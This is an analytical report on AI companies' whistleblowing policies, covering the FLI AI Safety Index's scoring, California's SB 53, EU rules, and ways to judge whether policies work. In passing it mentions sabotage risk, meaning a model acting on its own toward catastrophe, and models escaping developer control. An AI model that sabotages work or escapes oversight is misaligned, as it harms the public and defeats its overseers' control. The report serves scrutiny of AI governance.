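The institute grades companies in six domains. Whistleblowing falls under governance and accountability, which has four indicators. One is about the company's legal structure, and the other three are about whistleblowing:

- Policy transparency covers how much outsiders can read about the policy and its results.
- Policy quality covers how well the policy matches good practice, on 29 items.
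- Reporting culture and track record covers how the company has treated people who spoke up, what its contracts forbid, how its leaders respond to dissent, and whether staff have leaked information or left over safety.

The index gives numerical scores only for policy quality. The institute took most of the 29 items from ISO 37002, the International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and added some about AI. It scores each item from 0 to 10, and gives 0 if it finds no information. For track record, it describes good practice as having at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months.

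The 2026 edition uses public documents up to 3 June and a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Most of the whistleblowing questions are multiple choice. For example, a company describes its deadlines by picking one of six options, which range from no deadlines to a full set with a right to go to a regulator if the company misses them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey, but Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions.

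Seven outside experts then grade the companies, although not every expert grades every domain. Each expert sees the 29 scores and the written evidence on all four indicators, and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators. It converts the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0), averages them across experts, and then averages the six domain scores to get each company's overall grade.

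If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, policy quality would make up a quarter of the governance grade and about 4% of the overall grade. Another reviewer could ignore the quality scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the scores mattered. They clearly did not determine Meta's governance grade on their own. Meta's quality score was only 0.7 below OpenAI's, but it received a D+ for governance while OpenAI received a C. The panel explained that Meta's treatment of dissent undermined a reasonable policy.

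### The scores since 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024, followed by editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The July 2025 edition covered reporting culture. It credited Anthropic with publicly giving up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements a year earlier and recorded OpenAI's disputes over its exit documents. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the December edition and presented five companies' participation in the survey as a win for transparency. Five companies also took part in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

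The quality scores and governance grades below come from the two latest editions of the index. The December grades are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Policy quality, December 2025 | Policy quality, July 2026 | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | B− | B |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | C− | C− |
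| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | D | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | D | F |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | D+ | D− |
| Mistral | – | 0.5 | – | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | D | F |

A company's governance grade often doesn't follow its policy quality score. OpenAI's quality score rose after it revised its policy, yet its governance grade fell. The grades of DeepSeek and Z.ai fell from D to F, although their quality scores stayed at zero and the institute had found no whistleblowing incidents at either company. The panel had gained a new member, Robert Trager of Oxford, and reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no record. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. A small change in a governance grade is therefore poor evidence that a company has changed its whistleblowing policy.

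The quality scores also changed for reasons unrelated to the policies. Google told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that nothing had changed, but 11 of its 29 item scores did, and its average rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Its scores rose from 0 to 8 for protecting the staff who handle reports and from 0 to 5 for appeals, but fell from 10 to 0 for two-way anonymous reporting.

The same thing happened to xAI, which did not return the 2026 form. The institute scored xAI on its answers from late 2025, apparently the same ones it used the first time, and still changed six of the 29 scores. The institute may have had good reasons to be stricter on some items and more generous on others. But the changes to Google's scores moved the company's average by 0.7 points, more than twice the gap between first and third place.

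OpenAI and Anthropic had both done something new. After OpenAI set target dates for acknowledging reports and giving feedback, its scores on those two items rose from 0 to 10, which added 0.8 points to its average. The average rose by less than that overall, mainly because the institute cut OpenAI's scores on other items, including some where the company's text had become stronger.

Meta's rise was the largest, and more than half of it came from the four items about AI. Meta had scored 0 on all four in December, when it had not answered the whistleblowing questions. It then filled in the form and scored 10 on three of them. Meta may have improved its policy in the meantime, but it could also have got the same scores by ticking boxes about a policy it already had.

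### How the weighting decides the order

The Future of Life Institute groups the 29 items into five categories of different sizes. It averages the items in each category and then averages the five results, so an item in a small category counts for more than one in a large category. In December 2025, only 0.2 points separated the scores of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Category | Items | Weight of each item | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
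|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 2.5% | 7.38 | 8.13 | 6.75 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 2.9% | 5.57 | 6.71 | 7.14 |
| Investigations | 5 | 4% | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| System governance | 5 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 4 | 5% | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| **Average of the five categories** | | | **4.91** | **4.81** | **4.74** |
| **Average of all 29 items** | | | **5.07** | **5.21** | **4.97** |

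OpenAI's published score, for example, is 4.81, the average of 8.13, 6.71, 2.20, 0 and 7.00. If every item counted equally, OpenAI would come first with 151 of a possible 290 points, ahead of Google with 147 and Anthropic with 144.

OpenAI does better under equal weights because it was strongest in the largest category and weakest, relative to the other two, in the smallest. It scored 0 for protecting people who report that the company has deceived regulators, outside testers or the public. In the survey, it did not tick the box about misleading communications. That item is one of four in its category, so the missing ten points lowered OpenAI's overall score by half a point, whereas ten missing points on a reporting channel would have lowered it by a quarter of a point.

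The institute's method has some merit, because an index about AI safety should probably give some extra weight to whether staff can report a breach of a safety framework. Weighting every item equally would give the eight items on channels and coverage twice the influence of the four on AI. But the number of items in a category is a poor guide to how much each one matters. Acknowledging a report within seven days counts for 4%, while protection for disclosures to the media counts for 2.9%, and few whistleblowers would rank them in that order. The three companies are so close that neither method's ranking deserves much confidence.

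System governance makes up a fifth of the score, and almost every company gets zero for it. The category covers measures of effectiveness, data retention, secure documentation, training and independent certification. None of the 16 survey questions covers these, so a company with a private policy had no obvious place to report them. Even Anthropic, which has published a commitment to monitor its reporting policy, got 0 for all five items in 2026. Meta's 10 for training was the only score above zero in the category that year. Without system governance, the three leading companies would have averaged between 6.7 and 7.3.

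### Totals that do not match their items

The category averages in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 table mostly match the items beneath them, but Google's, xAI's and Mistral's do not. Recalculating from the items gives these results for the four highest-scoring companies:

| Category, July 2026 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8.25 | 6.38 | 8.38 | 6.88 |
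| Protection from retaliation | 7.00 | 7.86 | 7.43 | 5.71 |
| Investigations | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.60 | 1.60 |
| System governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10.00 | 10.00 (published as 9) | 5.50 | 7.50 |
| **Recalculated average** | **5.65** | **5.85** | **5.38** | **4.74** |
| **Published average** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** |

Google scored 10 on all four AI items, so its average for that category should be 10, but the institute published 9. Google's published overall score of 5.6 uses that 9. If the item scores are correct, its overall score should be 5.8, which would put it first. Google's average in this category was exactly 9 in December, so the institute may have updated the items but not the average. Or the average may be right and one of the item scores wrong.

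xAI's figures appear to contain the same kind of error. Its published averages are all identical to those from December, but its new item scores give an overall average of 1.2, not 1.0. Mistral's published averages match Alibaba's in every category, but its own item scores give an overall average of 0.1. These errors do not change which companies are near the bottom. At the top, equal weights would now leave three companies nearly tied on a 290-point scale, with 171 points for Google, 170 for Anthropic and 169 for OpenAI.

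### Comparing the scores with the policies

Anthropic scored 10 on ten items in December 2025, when nobody outside the company could read its policy. It scored 0 for accessibility. Most of what the institute knew about the policy came from the survey. For example, Anthropic answered that it broadly protected people who go to outside parties such as regulators and journalists, which helped it score 10 for protecting disclosures to the media.

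In 2026 the institute scored OpenAI and Anthropic on their published policies, Google on its survey answers, and Meta on a mixture of survey answers and a harassment policy. Anthropic's score on this item fell from 10 to 0 as a result. Its survey answer may still have been true, because its internal whistleblowing policy could contain a protection that the published document lacks. Google kept the 10 it had received for its survey answer, because it had published nothing that could show a gap. Anthropic would have scored better on this item if it had kept its policy private, but publishing still helped it overall by raising its accessibility score from 0 to 10.

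OpenAI's 10 for media disclosures in December is harder to defend, because its 2024 policy was already public and promised nothing to people who went to the press. The Future of Life Institute's survey covered regulators, journalists and civil society groups in a single question. OpenAI chose the most generous answer but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Elsewhere on the form, it said its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure. The institute had the policy and both notes but still gave full marks. It lowered the score to 5 in 2026, which is more reasonable because OpenAI's new appendix describes when EU law may protect public disclosure.

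OpenAI also scored 10 in December for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibited, although its 2024 policy contained no such list. When asked in the survey which kinds the policy named, OpenAI replied that the law already defines retaliation to include dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. That may be correct, but an employee could not have learned it from the policy.

Google claimed the most complete set of deadlines on the form, but the institute gave it 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback in both editions. It is sensible to doubt a claim that nobody can check, but the institute accepted Google's claim about media disclosures, which nobody can check either. Full marks for the deadlines would have raised Google's December score from 4.9 to 5.6 and given it a clear lead.

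Several of OpenAI's scores in 2026 also conflict with its current policy:

- **Reporting to outside bodies about AI risks (0).** OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports to authorities, including the California Attorney General. The institute may have wanted a specialist body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but its own description of the item includes regulators. OpenAI had scored 10 in December under a weaker text.
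- **Two-way anonymous reporting (0).** OpenAI's Integrity Line allows this, and the institute gave it a 10 in December.
- **A separate channel for reports about senior executives (10).** OpenAI's policy gives staff no direct route to the board. Anthropic scored 0 on this item, although the first published version of its policy had a separate route for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer.
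- **Acknowledgement and feedback (10 each).** OpenAI's target dates do not cover AI safety concerns, which are the reports that matter most in an index of AI safety.

Some of these scores are too low and others too high, so correcting them all would barely change OpenAI's average. Giving the company full marks for outside bodies and two-way reporting would raise its average from 5.4 to 6.1, ahead of Google and Anthropic. Also removing its points for the executive channel and halving those for the deadlines would bring the average back down to 5.5.

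Other readers might score these items differently. The institute publishes a number for each item but no explanation, so readers cannot tell a deliberate judgement from a mistake. It could solve most of this problem by adding a sentence of reasoning to each score and noting whether the score rests on a published text or a survey answer. Companies could then also challenge specific scores.

### Unverified claims and overlapping assessors

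The main weakness in the index's evidence is that the Future of Life Institute cannot verify what individual companies tell it. The institute says it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The quality scores make this harder, because a 0 can mean either that a company lacks a protection or that outsiders don't know about it. DeepSeek's 0.0 is good evidence that it has disclosed nothing about whistleblowing, but it shows little about which protections its employees have.

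The institute supports AIWI's campaign, and AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality. Two panellists are also connected to the campaign. Stuart Russell signed its call, and Sneha Revanur is the founder and president of Encode, which also signed. The institute writes that it chose panellists without conflicts of interest. Readers should know that people who support a transparency campaign are grading companies partly on transparency, although that support is not a financial conflict.

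The index also overlaps with other assessors' work. SaferAI supplied evidence for the grades on safety frameworks, and the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another domain. SaferAI's own criteria include speak-up culture, so a company's promises to whistleblowers may affect its overall grade in the index through two domains.

None of this shows that anyone adjusted a score to help the campaign. Google scored higher than OpenAI, even though OpenAI has published its policy and Google has not.

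## Does the law require companies to publish these policies?

Neither California nor the European Union requires AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell certain staff about their legal rights. The EU's code of practice for AI developers mentions a company's website as one place to put the policy, but a copy that only staff can read would also satisfy the code. Laws in New York and Illinois and a bill in Congress seem unlikely to change this.

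A company can therefore have a good whistleblowing channel and explain it to every employee without outsiders seeing any of it. Whether the law requires a company to have a channel, whether it requires the company to tell staff about it, and whether it requires the company to tell the public are separate questions.

### The channel and the notice to staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The whistleblower provisions belong to the state's labour code, and FindLaw's copy, current to 1 January 2026, contains these duties:

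- A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously.
- It must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response.
- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.
- Every frontier developer, large or not, must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can do this with a permanent notice in the workplace, or with a written notice each year that staff acknowledge.

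The channel has to accept good-faith reports of a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not give an employee who suspects accounting fraud the right to an anonymous channel.

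To give an anonymous person the monthly updates, a company practically needs a channel that can send messages back, so a simple suggestion box would not be enough.

The law is vaguer about who should run the channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the statute does not explain what makes a process "reasonable", so a company might put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive who could be the subject of a report. The law also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

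### Which employees and companies SB 53 covers

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone, and the theft of model weights, if it leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent such thefts. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading is right.

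California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, including a breach of SB 53. But employees outside the group SB 53 covers have no special protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Neither law protects contractors or staff whose contracts are not under California law.

This uncertainty also affects who hears about the channel. A company that reads the definition narrowly can send its yearly notice to a few dozen people and leave out an engineer who has noticed a serious problem. It doesn't have to tell the public or the engineer how it interpreted the definition.

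Outsiders can't be sure which companies have these duties. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, with xAI as a smaller one. That count depended on what companies had disclosed about their training runs, and it is probably out of date. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests it considers itself covered. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue should put xAI well over the threshold.

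### What SB 53 makes public

Large developers must publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, from the assessment of dangerous capabilities to the security of model weights. The topic closest to whistleblowing is "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. A company could describe its reporting channel under that heading, but it could also write only about committees and sign-offs.

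A company that did include the channel in its framework could face a much larger penalty for breaking that promise than if it had made the promise only in a staff policy. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to LawAI, the state's fine for breaking the whistleblower rules is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue. The larger penalty is a good reason for campaigners to want the channel in the framework, but a company's lawyers will see it as a reason to leave the channel out.

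The California Legislature justified making safety frameworks compulsory by finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The same criticism applies to whistleblowing policies. There is still a case for treating the two differently, because safety frameworks concern dangers to the public, while employees can use a reporting channel even if nobody outside the company has read about it. That case is weaker for contractors and job candidates, because companies do not have to give them the notice.

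Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must report each year, from 1 January 2027, on the whistleblower reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This annual report goes to the legislature and the governor in anonymised, aggregated form, and need not name any company. It will cover only reports that reached the Attorney General, so a warning that stayed inside OpenAI or Anthropic won't appear in it. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them.

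### OpenAI's policy compared with SB 53

AIWI compared OpenAI's January 2026 policy with SB 53 and found that the policy met the core structural requirements: anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and the right to report outside the company. AIWI also found four requirements that the policy does not explicitly promise to meet, though two of the four are less strict in the statute than in AIWI's summary.

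| Missing from the policy, according to AIWI | What SB 53 requires | What OpenAI's policy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates to the person who reported | An update every month on the investigation and the company's actions | An update within 30 days for misconduct; no dates for AI safety concerns |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Sharing of reports and responses at least once a quarter | Board committees may hear of some cases |
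| Annual notice of rights, "displayed at all times" | Clear notice, for which either a permanent display or a yearly letter is enough | A link to SB 53, but no promise of a notice |
| A separate process for reports about senior leaders | No duty to share a report with an officer or director it accuses | No separate process |

SB 53 lets a company choose between two ways of giving notice, but AIWI treats them as a single requirement. When a report accuses a senior leader, the law removes the company's duty to share the report with that person, but it doesn't create a separate reporting route or expressly forbid the company from sharing it. AIWI's version of these rules would protect people better, and OpenAI would do well to adopt it, but OpenAI does not breach SB 53 by leaving it out.

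The other two omissions do not prove a breach either. SB 53 requires companies to follow certain procedures, but not to describe them in a policy. OpenAI meets the duty to send monthly updates if its Compliance team sends them, even though its policy mentions only one update. A company could also copy the statute into its policy word for word and still break the law by never sending an update.

Leaving this information out of the policy can still hurt employees. Suppose a covered employee in San Francisco reports anonymously that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If her report meets SB 53's definition, she is legally entitled to a monthly update that covers the company's actions. If she has read only the policy, she won't know that she can complain when no update arrives. The legal notice should include this information, but outsiders have no right to see the notice,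 so they can't check whether it does.

AIWI praises OpenAI's policy for not limiting the anonymous channel to particular employees, and takes this as a sign that the company regards all its staff as covered. That may be too hopeful, because a company can open a hotline to everyone because one hotline is simpler to run, and still argue in court that a particular employee was not covered.

### The European Union

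The EU Whistleblowing Directive requires larger employers to set up internal reporting channels and to provide clear and easily accessible information on how to report to the authorities. One of the directive's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, suggests putting this information on the company's website, since suppliers and other outsiders may need it too. A company could do so on a single page without publishing its internal policy.

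The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff from the nonprofit METR, Kodama and Chen (2026) wrote that people with contracts under EU law would have enforceable protection from retaliation from August 2026. The change affects what employees can safely report, but not whether companies must publish their whistleblowing policies.

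The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of that chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code. Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to start in August 2026.

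Measure 8.3 of the code covers healthy risk culture. One of its examples is informing workers every year of the company's whistleblower protection policy and making it "readily available to workers such as by publishing it on their website". Kodama and Chen describe this as a commitment by signatories, which is slightly stronger than the code, where it is an example of a healthy culture.

The distinction makes little difference to outsiders. Even if the measure were a firm duty, it would only require companies to make the policy available to workers, and the words "such as" make a website one option among several. A company could comply by putting the policy on its internal network and emailing everyone a link once a year. xAI's explanation that its policy applies only to its own employees would not excuse it from a duty to publish, but it is compatible with Measure 8.3 as long as those employees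 can find the policy.

So Google and xAI's failure to publish their policies after signing the code doesn't show that they have broken it. The measure is more useful to campaigners as an argument for publication, because the companies signed a document that treats publication as a normal way to inform staff, and this makes it harder for them to claim that publishing is unreasonable.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. According to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. Officials might therefore learn more about Meta's internal rules, but the public would not.

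### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and publish more detailed safety frameworks. A more detailed framework might mention how staff raise concerns, but neither of these differences requires developers to publish a whistleblowing policy.

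Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, requires independent audits from 2028. These audits could provide some evidence of how well a company's reporting channel works, if auditors examine it. An auditor checking whether a company follows its published safety framework might compare a deadline promised in the framework with the case records. If the framework doesn't mention the channel, the auditor may have no reason to examine it.

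The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November 2026. According to Legal 500, employees and contractors could report an AI company under the bill for failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Ignoring a warning received through the company's own reporting channel could count as such a failure. But the bill is meant to prevent retaliation, and a company could comply with it while keeping its policy private. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

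Another federal bill that could affect the state laws, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Its backers said in September that it would bring the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a broad enough version of the bill might end California employees' right to monthly updates.

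That now looks less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

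## Can outsiders tell whether a written policy works?

Outsiders can rarely tell that a whistleblowing policy works, though they sometimes learn that one has failed because an employee who suffered retaliation sues or talks to a newspaper. If an engineer reports a skipped test and the company quietly runs the test, nobody outside hears about it. Figures on how staff use internal reporting channels would help, but the Future of Life Institute gave all nine developers in its 2026 index 0 out of 10 for measuring how well their reporting systems perform. The closest thing to a published figure is a statement that Anthropic made to METR in 2025.

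### What three reports can mean

If an AI company announces that its staff reported three safety problems last year, outsiders can't tell whether those were all the problems that occurred or only three of thirty. The company can't tell from its case files either, because unreported problems don't appear there.

A second year of figures may not show whether the policy works either. If reports rise from three to nine, the company may have become more careless, or its staff may have become more willing to speak up. The rise probably reflects willingness if it comes just after all staff had training on the hotline, but it may reflect carelessness if it comes after the company halved its testing time.

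AIWI treats the share of anonymous reports as a sign of how far staff trust the system. If eight in ten people who report withhold their names, they are probably afraid of something. A low share is harder to interpret, because frightened people who doubt the hotline's anonymity may not report at all. The total number of reports helps to interpret it. If the anonymous share falls from 80% to 40% while reports rise from 10 to 30, anonymous reports have risen from 8 to 12 and named ones from 2 to 18, so more people are reporting both anonymously and by name. If the share falls by the same amount while reports drop from 10 to 5, anonymous reports have fallen from 8 to 2, and some people who would have reported anonymously are probably not reporting at all.

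The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that the company confirms. A rate near zero could mean that staff are often mistaken or that investigators protect management. A rate near 100% may mean that staff wait until they are certain before reporting, when they should raise safety doubts earlier. OpenAI could calculate this rate for misconduct reports but would struggle to do so for AI safety concerns, because its reviews of those concerns produce no finding on whether the danger was real.

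Whether a check finds retaliation depends partly on when the company makes it. OpenAI's policy mentions a check 30 to 45 days after the company closes certain kinds of cases. The Future of Life Institute's standard is at least 12 months of monitoring, and the institute gave every company it assessed, including OpenAI, 0 on that item. The longer period makes sense because a manager who wants revenge may wait for the next appraisal or pay review.

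Departures are easier to count. Suppose ten people gave their names when they reported, and four left within a year, compared with 12% of all staff. If reporters left at the ordinary rate, four or more of the ten would leave only about 2% of the time. That is a good reason to ask why they left, but it doesn't prove retaliation, because someone who has watched the company skip a safety test may want to leave anyway. With only three reporters, at least one would leave about a third of the time at the ordinary rate, so a single departure would be very weak evidence of retaliation.

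A company can also survey the people who made reports. Those whose reports it rejected will tend to be less satisfied, so the survey should ask about their treatment separately from the outcome. Asking whether anyone treated them worse afterwards, and whether they would report again, is more useful than asking for a satisfaction score. The survey also needs to include people who have left the company, since they may have had the worst experience.

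Outside assessors have not requested these figures in any standard way. In the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asks whether a company's policy sets out remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement, but not whether anyone has ever received one.

### Anthropic's answer to METR

In August 2025 METR began an official review of Anthropic's draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures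 against them.

AIWI later cited this as informal information on how staff use Anthropic's system, but it is very limited. The answer covers only one kind of risk, so it leaves out, for example, any report about a skipped biological test. A count of zero is also hard to interpret, because it fits both a company with no breaches and one where nobody dared to report a breach.

Another of Anthropic's answers shows why outsiders should want to check such statements. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A company can give a wrong answer without lying. For example, an executive who says there have been no reports may not know that an engineer made one to a manager and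 it went no further.

METR also wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to a checklist about the model. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging service, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one, whose account did not substantially differ from the company's. Although the checklist was about the model, an assessor could use the same kind of interview to test a company's claims about its whistleblowing channel.

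METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that claims of having found nothing concerning would be more convincing. Likewise, a company's claim that nobody has used its whistleblowing channel to report a concern is more convincing if it can show that staff know about the channel and have used it for other things.

In December 2025 Anthropic promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy. AIWI wrote that Anthropic would be the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it published reports on the policy's usage and outcomes. Anthropic does not appear to have published any such reports. Its board should already be receiving quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, so adding up the totals would take little extra work. Outsiders have continued to scrutinize the company on other subjects. The reviews of its August 2026 Risk Report that METR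 lists are about misalignment and automated research.

Anthropic's promise is also hard to check because Anthropic did not specify what it would measure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government. Eleven companies got 0 for protecting model weights, but as in the AI Safety Index, this may mean only that they had disclosed too little. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest a public report after six months. Anthropic could do this for its reporting policy by stating which figures it will publish and when.

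### Asking the staff

A staff survey can reach people who saw a problem and kept quiet, whom a count of reports misses. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark is that 70% of staff can raise safety concerns without fear, and checking it depends on such a survey. Yet the institute's 2026 index cites no such survey for any of the nine companies.

The best available substitute is AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey of insiders. They are good evidence that some insiders don't know or trust their employer's system, but not of how common this is at a particular company, because people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried and AIWI's summaries don't break the results down by employer.

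A company's own survey could have the opposite bias. Suppose a company sends the question to 1,000 employees, 200 answer, and 160 of those agree that they can speak without fear. The company could announce 80%, well above the benchmark. But the true figure could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 800 who didn't answer would have agreed, to 96%, if all of them would have. Employees who fear that managers will trace their answers are probably less likely to respond, so the company should publish the response rate with the result.

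An average can also hide the views of the employees who matter most. A company with 3,000 employees could pass the 70% mark even if all 60 people who test its models for dangerous abilities disagreed. Publishing a separate result for those 60 would solve this, though doing the same for a team of five might reveal who had complained.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Many people will agree that they can raise concerns without fear if they are thinking of a comment in a meeting, but fewer might agree that they would use the hotline to report their own vice-president. Employees' knowledge of the policy is easier to test than their trust in it, because a surveyor can describe a skipped safety test, ask staff where they could report it and whether they could stay anonymous, and check their answers against the policy.

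Even a company with many researchers can run a survey that needs improvement. METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic change the framing of an internal survey on how its staff use its models, enlarge the sample and offer finer answer options. That survey was not about whistleblowing, but a survey about fear at work would need at least as much care, and preferably an outside firm to run it.

### Meta's policy and Sarah Wynn-Williams

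A company's treatment of past critics is the only kind of evidence of how its policy performs that outsiders can now collect themselves. That treatment can differ from the written rules. For example, the expert panel for the 2026 index considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company's treatment of dissent undermined it.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, and an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Transformer describes her theatrically sealing her lips on stage in London in late 2025 whenever the conversation approached Facebook. By June 2026, her lawyer was saying he could not promote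 the book either.

This is strong evidence that Meta will use a contract against a former executive who criticises it in public. It is weaker evidence about Meta's internal channel, because the dispute was about a book, not Meta's handling of an internal report. She also worked in public policy, and Meta might treat an engineer's warning about a model differently. Still, an engineer deciding whether to report has to consider what she could do if Meta ignored her, and the case is a good indication of what might happen if she had signed a similar agreement and went public.

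Readers of the index could have seen the weak point in Meta's policy from the item scores. Meta received full marks for listing forms of retaliation and for protecting people who report in good faith, but 0 for stating that contracts cannot stop safety-related whistleblowing. On its own, that 0 might mean only that Meta had such a statement and did not disclose it, but the arbitration makes that explanation less likely.

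Alibaba has also departed from its written policy. Its code promises that people who report will not suffer retaliation. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, and three months later dismissed the employee for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. It also fired ten other employees for publicising the case.

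But accusations of retaliation are not always correct. The index also includes Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in London, who told an employment tribunal that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. Google, which had dismissed the manager, denied retaliating, and the judge rejected all three of her claims. An assessor who counted her case against Google before the judgment would have had to correct the score.

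### When nobody complains

The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That could mean these companies treat their staff well. It could also mean that nobody has reported anything, that people who reported concerns settled privately, or that few journalists cover the companies.

OpenAI's old exit agreements show how long a problem can stay hidden. They seem to date from 2017, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, but the public learned of the terms only in 2024. AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong estimating that more than 500 people may have signed. Someone who searched the news in 2023 for complaints about OpenAI's contracts might have found none and concluded that there was no problem.

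Contracts can also stop people from going to the authorities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that private employers' practices can make staff less willing to report possible lawbreaking to federal agencies.

A lack of reported incidents is better evidence where people are free to speak. The institute knows of no whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the summer 2025 index. Anthropic has publicly given up non-disparagement terms that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns, so someone who suffered retaliation there for raising one could probably say so. A lack of reports would be weaker evidence at a company that still enforces such terms. It is also weaker evidence about Anthropic before mid-2024, because its standard severance agreements contained similar terms until then.

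Leaks are no easier to interpret. The institute treats a low number of public leaks as a sign of good practice, because a company that deals with problems internally gives staff less reason to go to the press. But fear can also prevent leaks. According to a collection of cases published by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who could have seen leaked information. If OpenAI had fewer leaks after that, outsiders could not tell whether its staff had become happier or more cautious.

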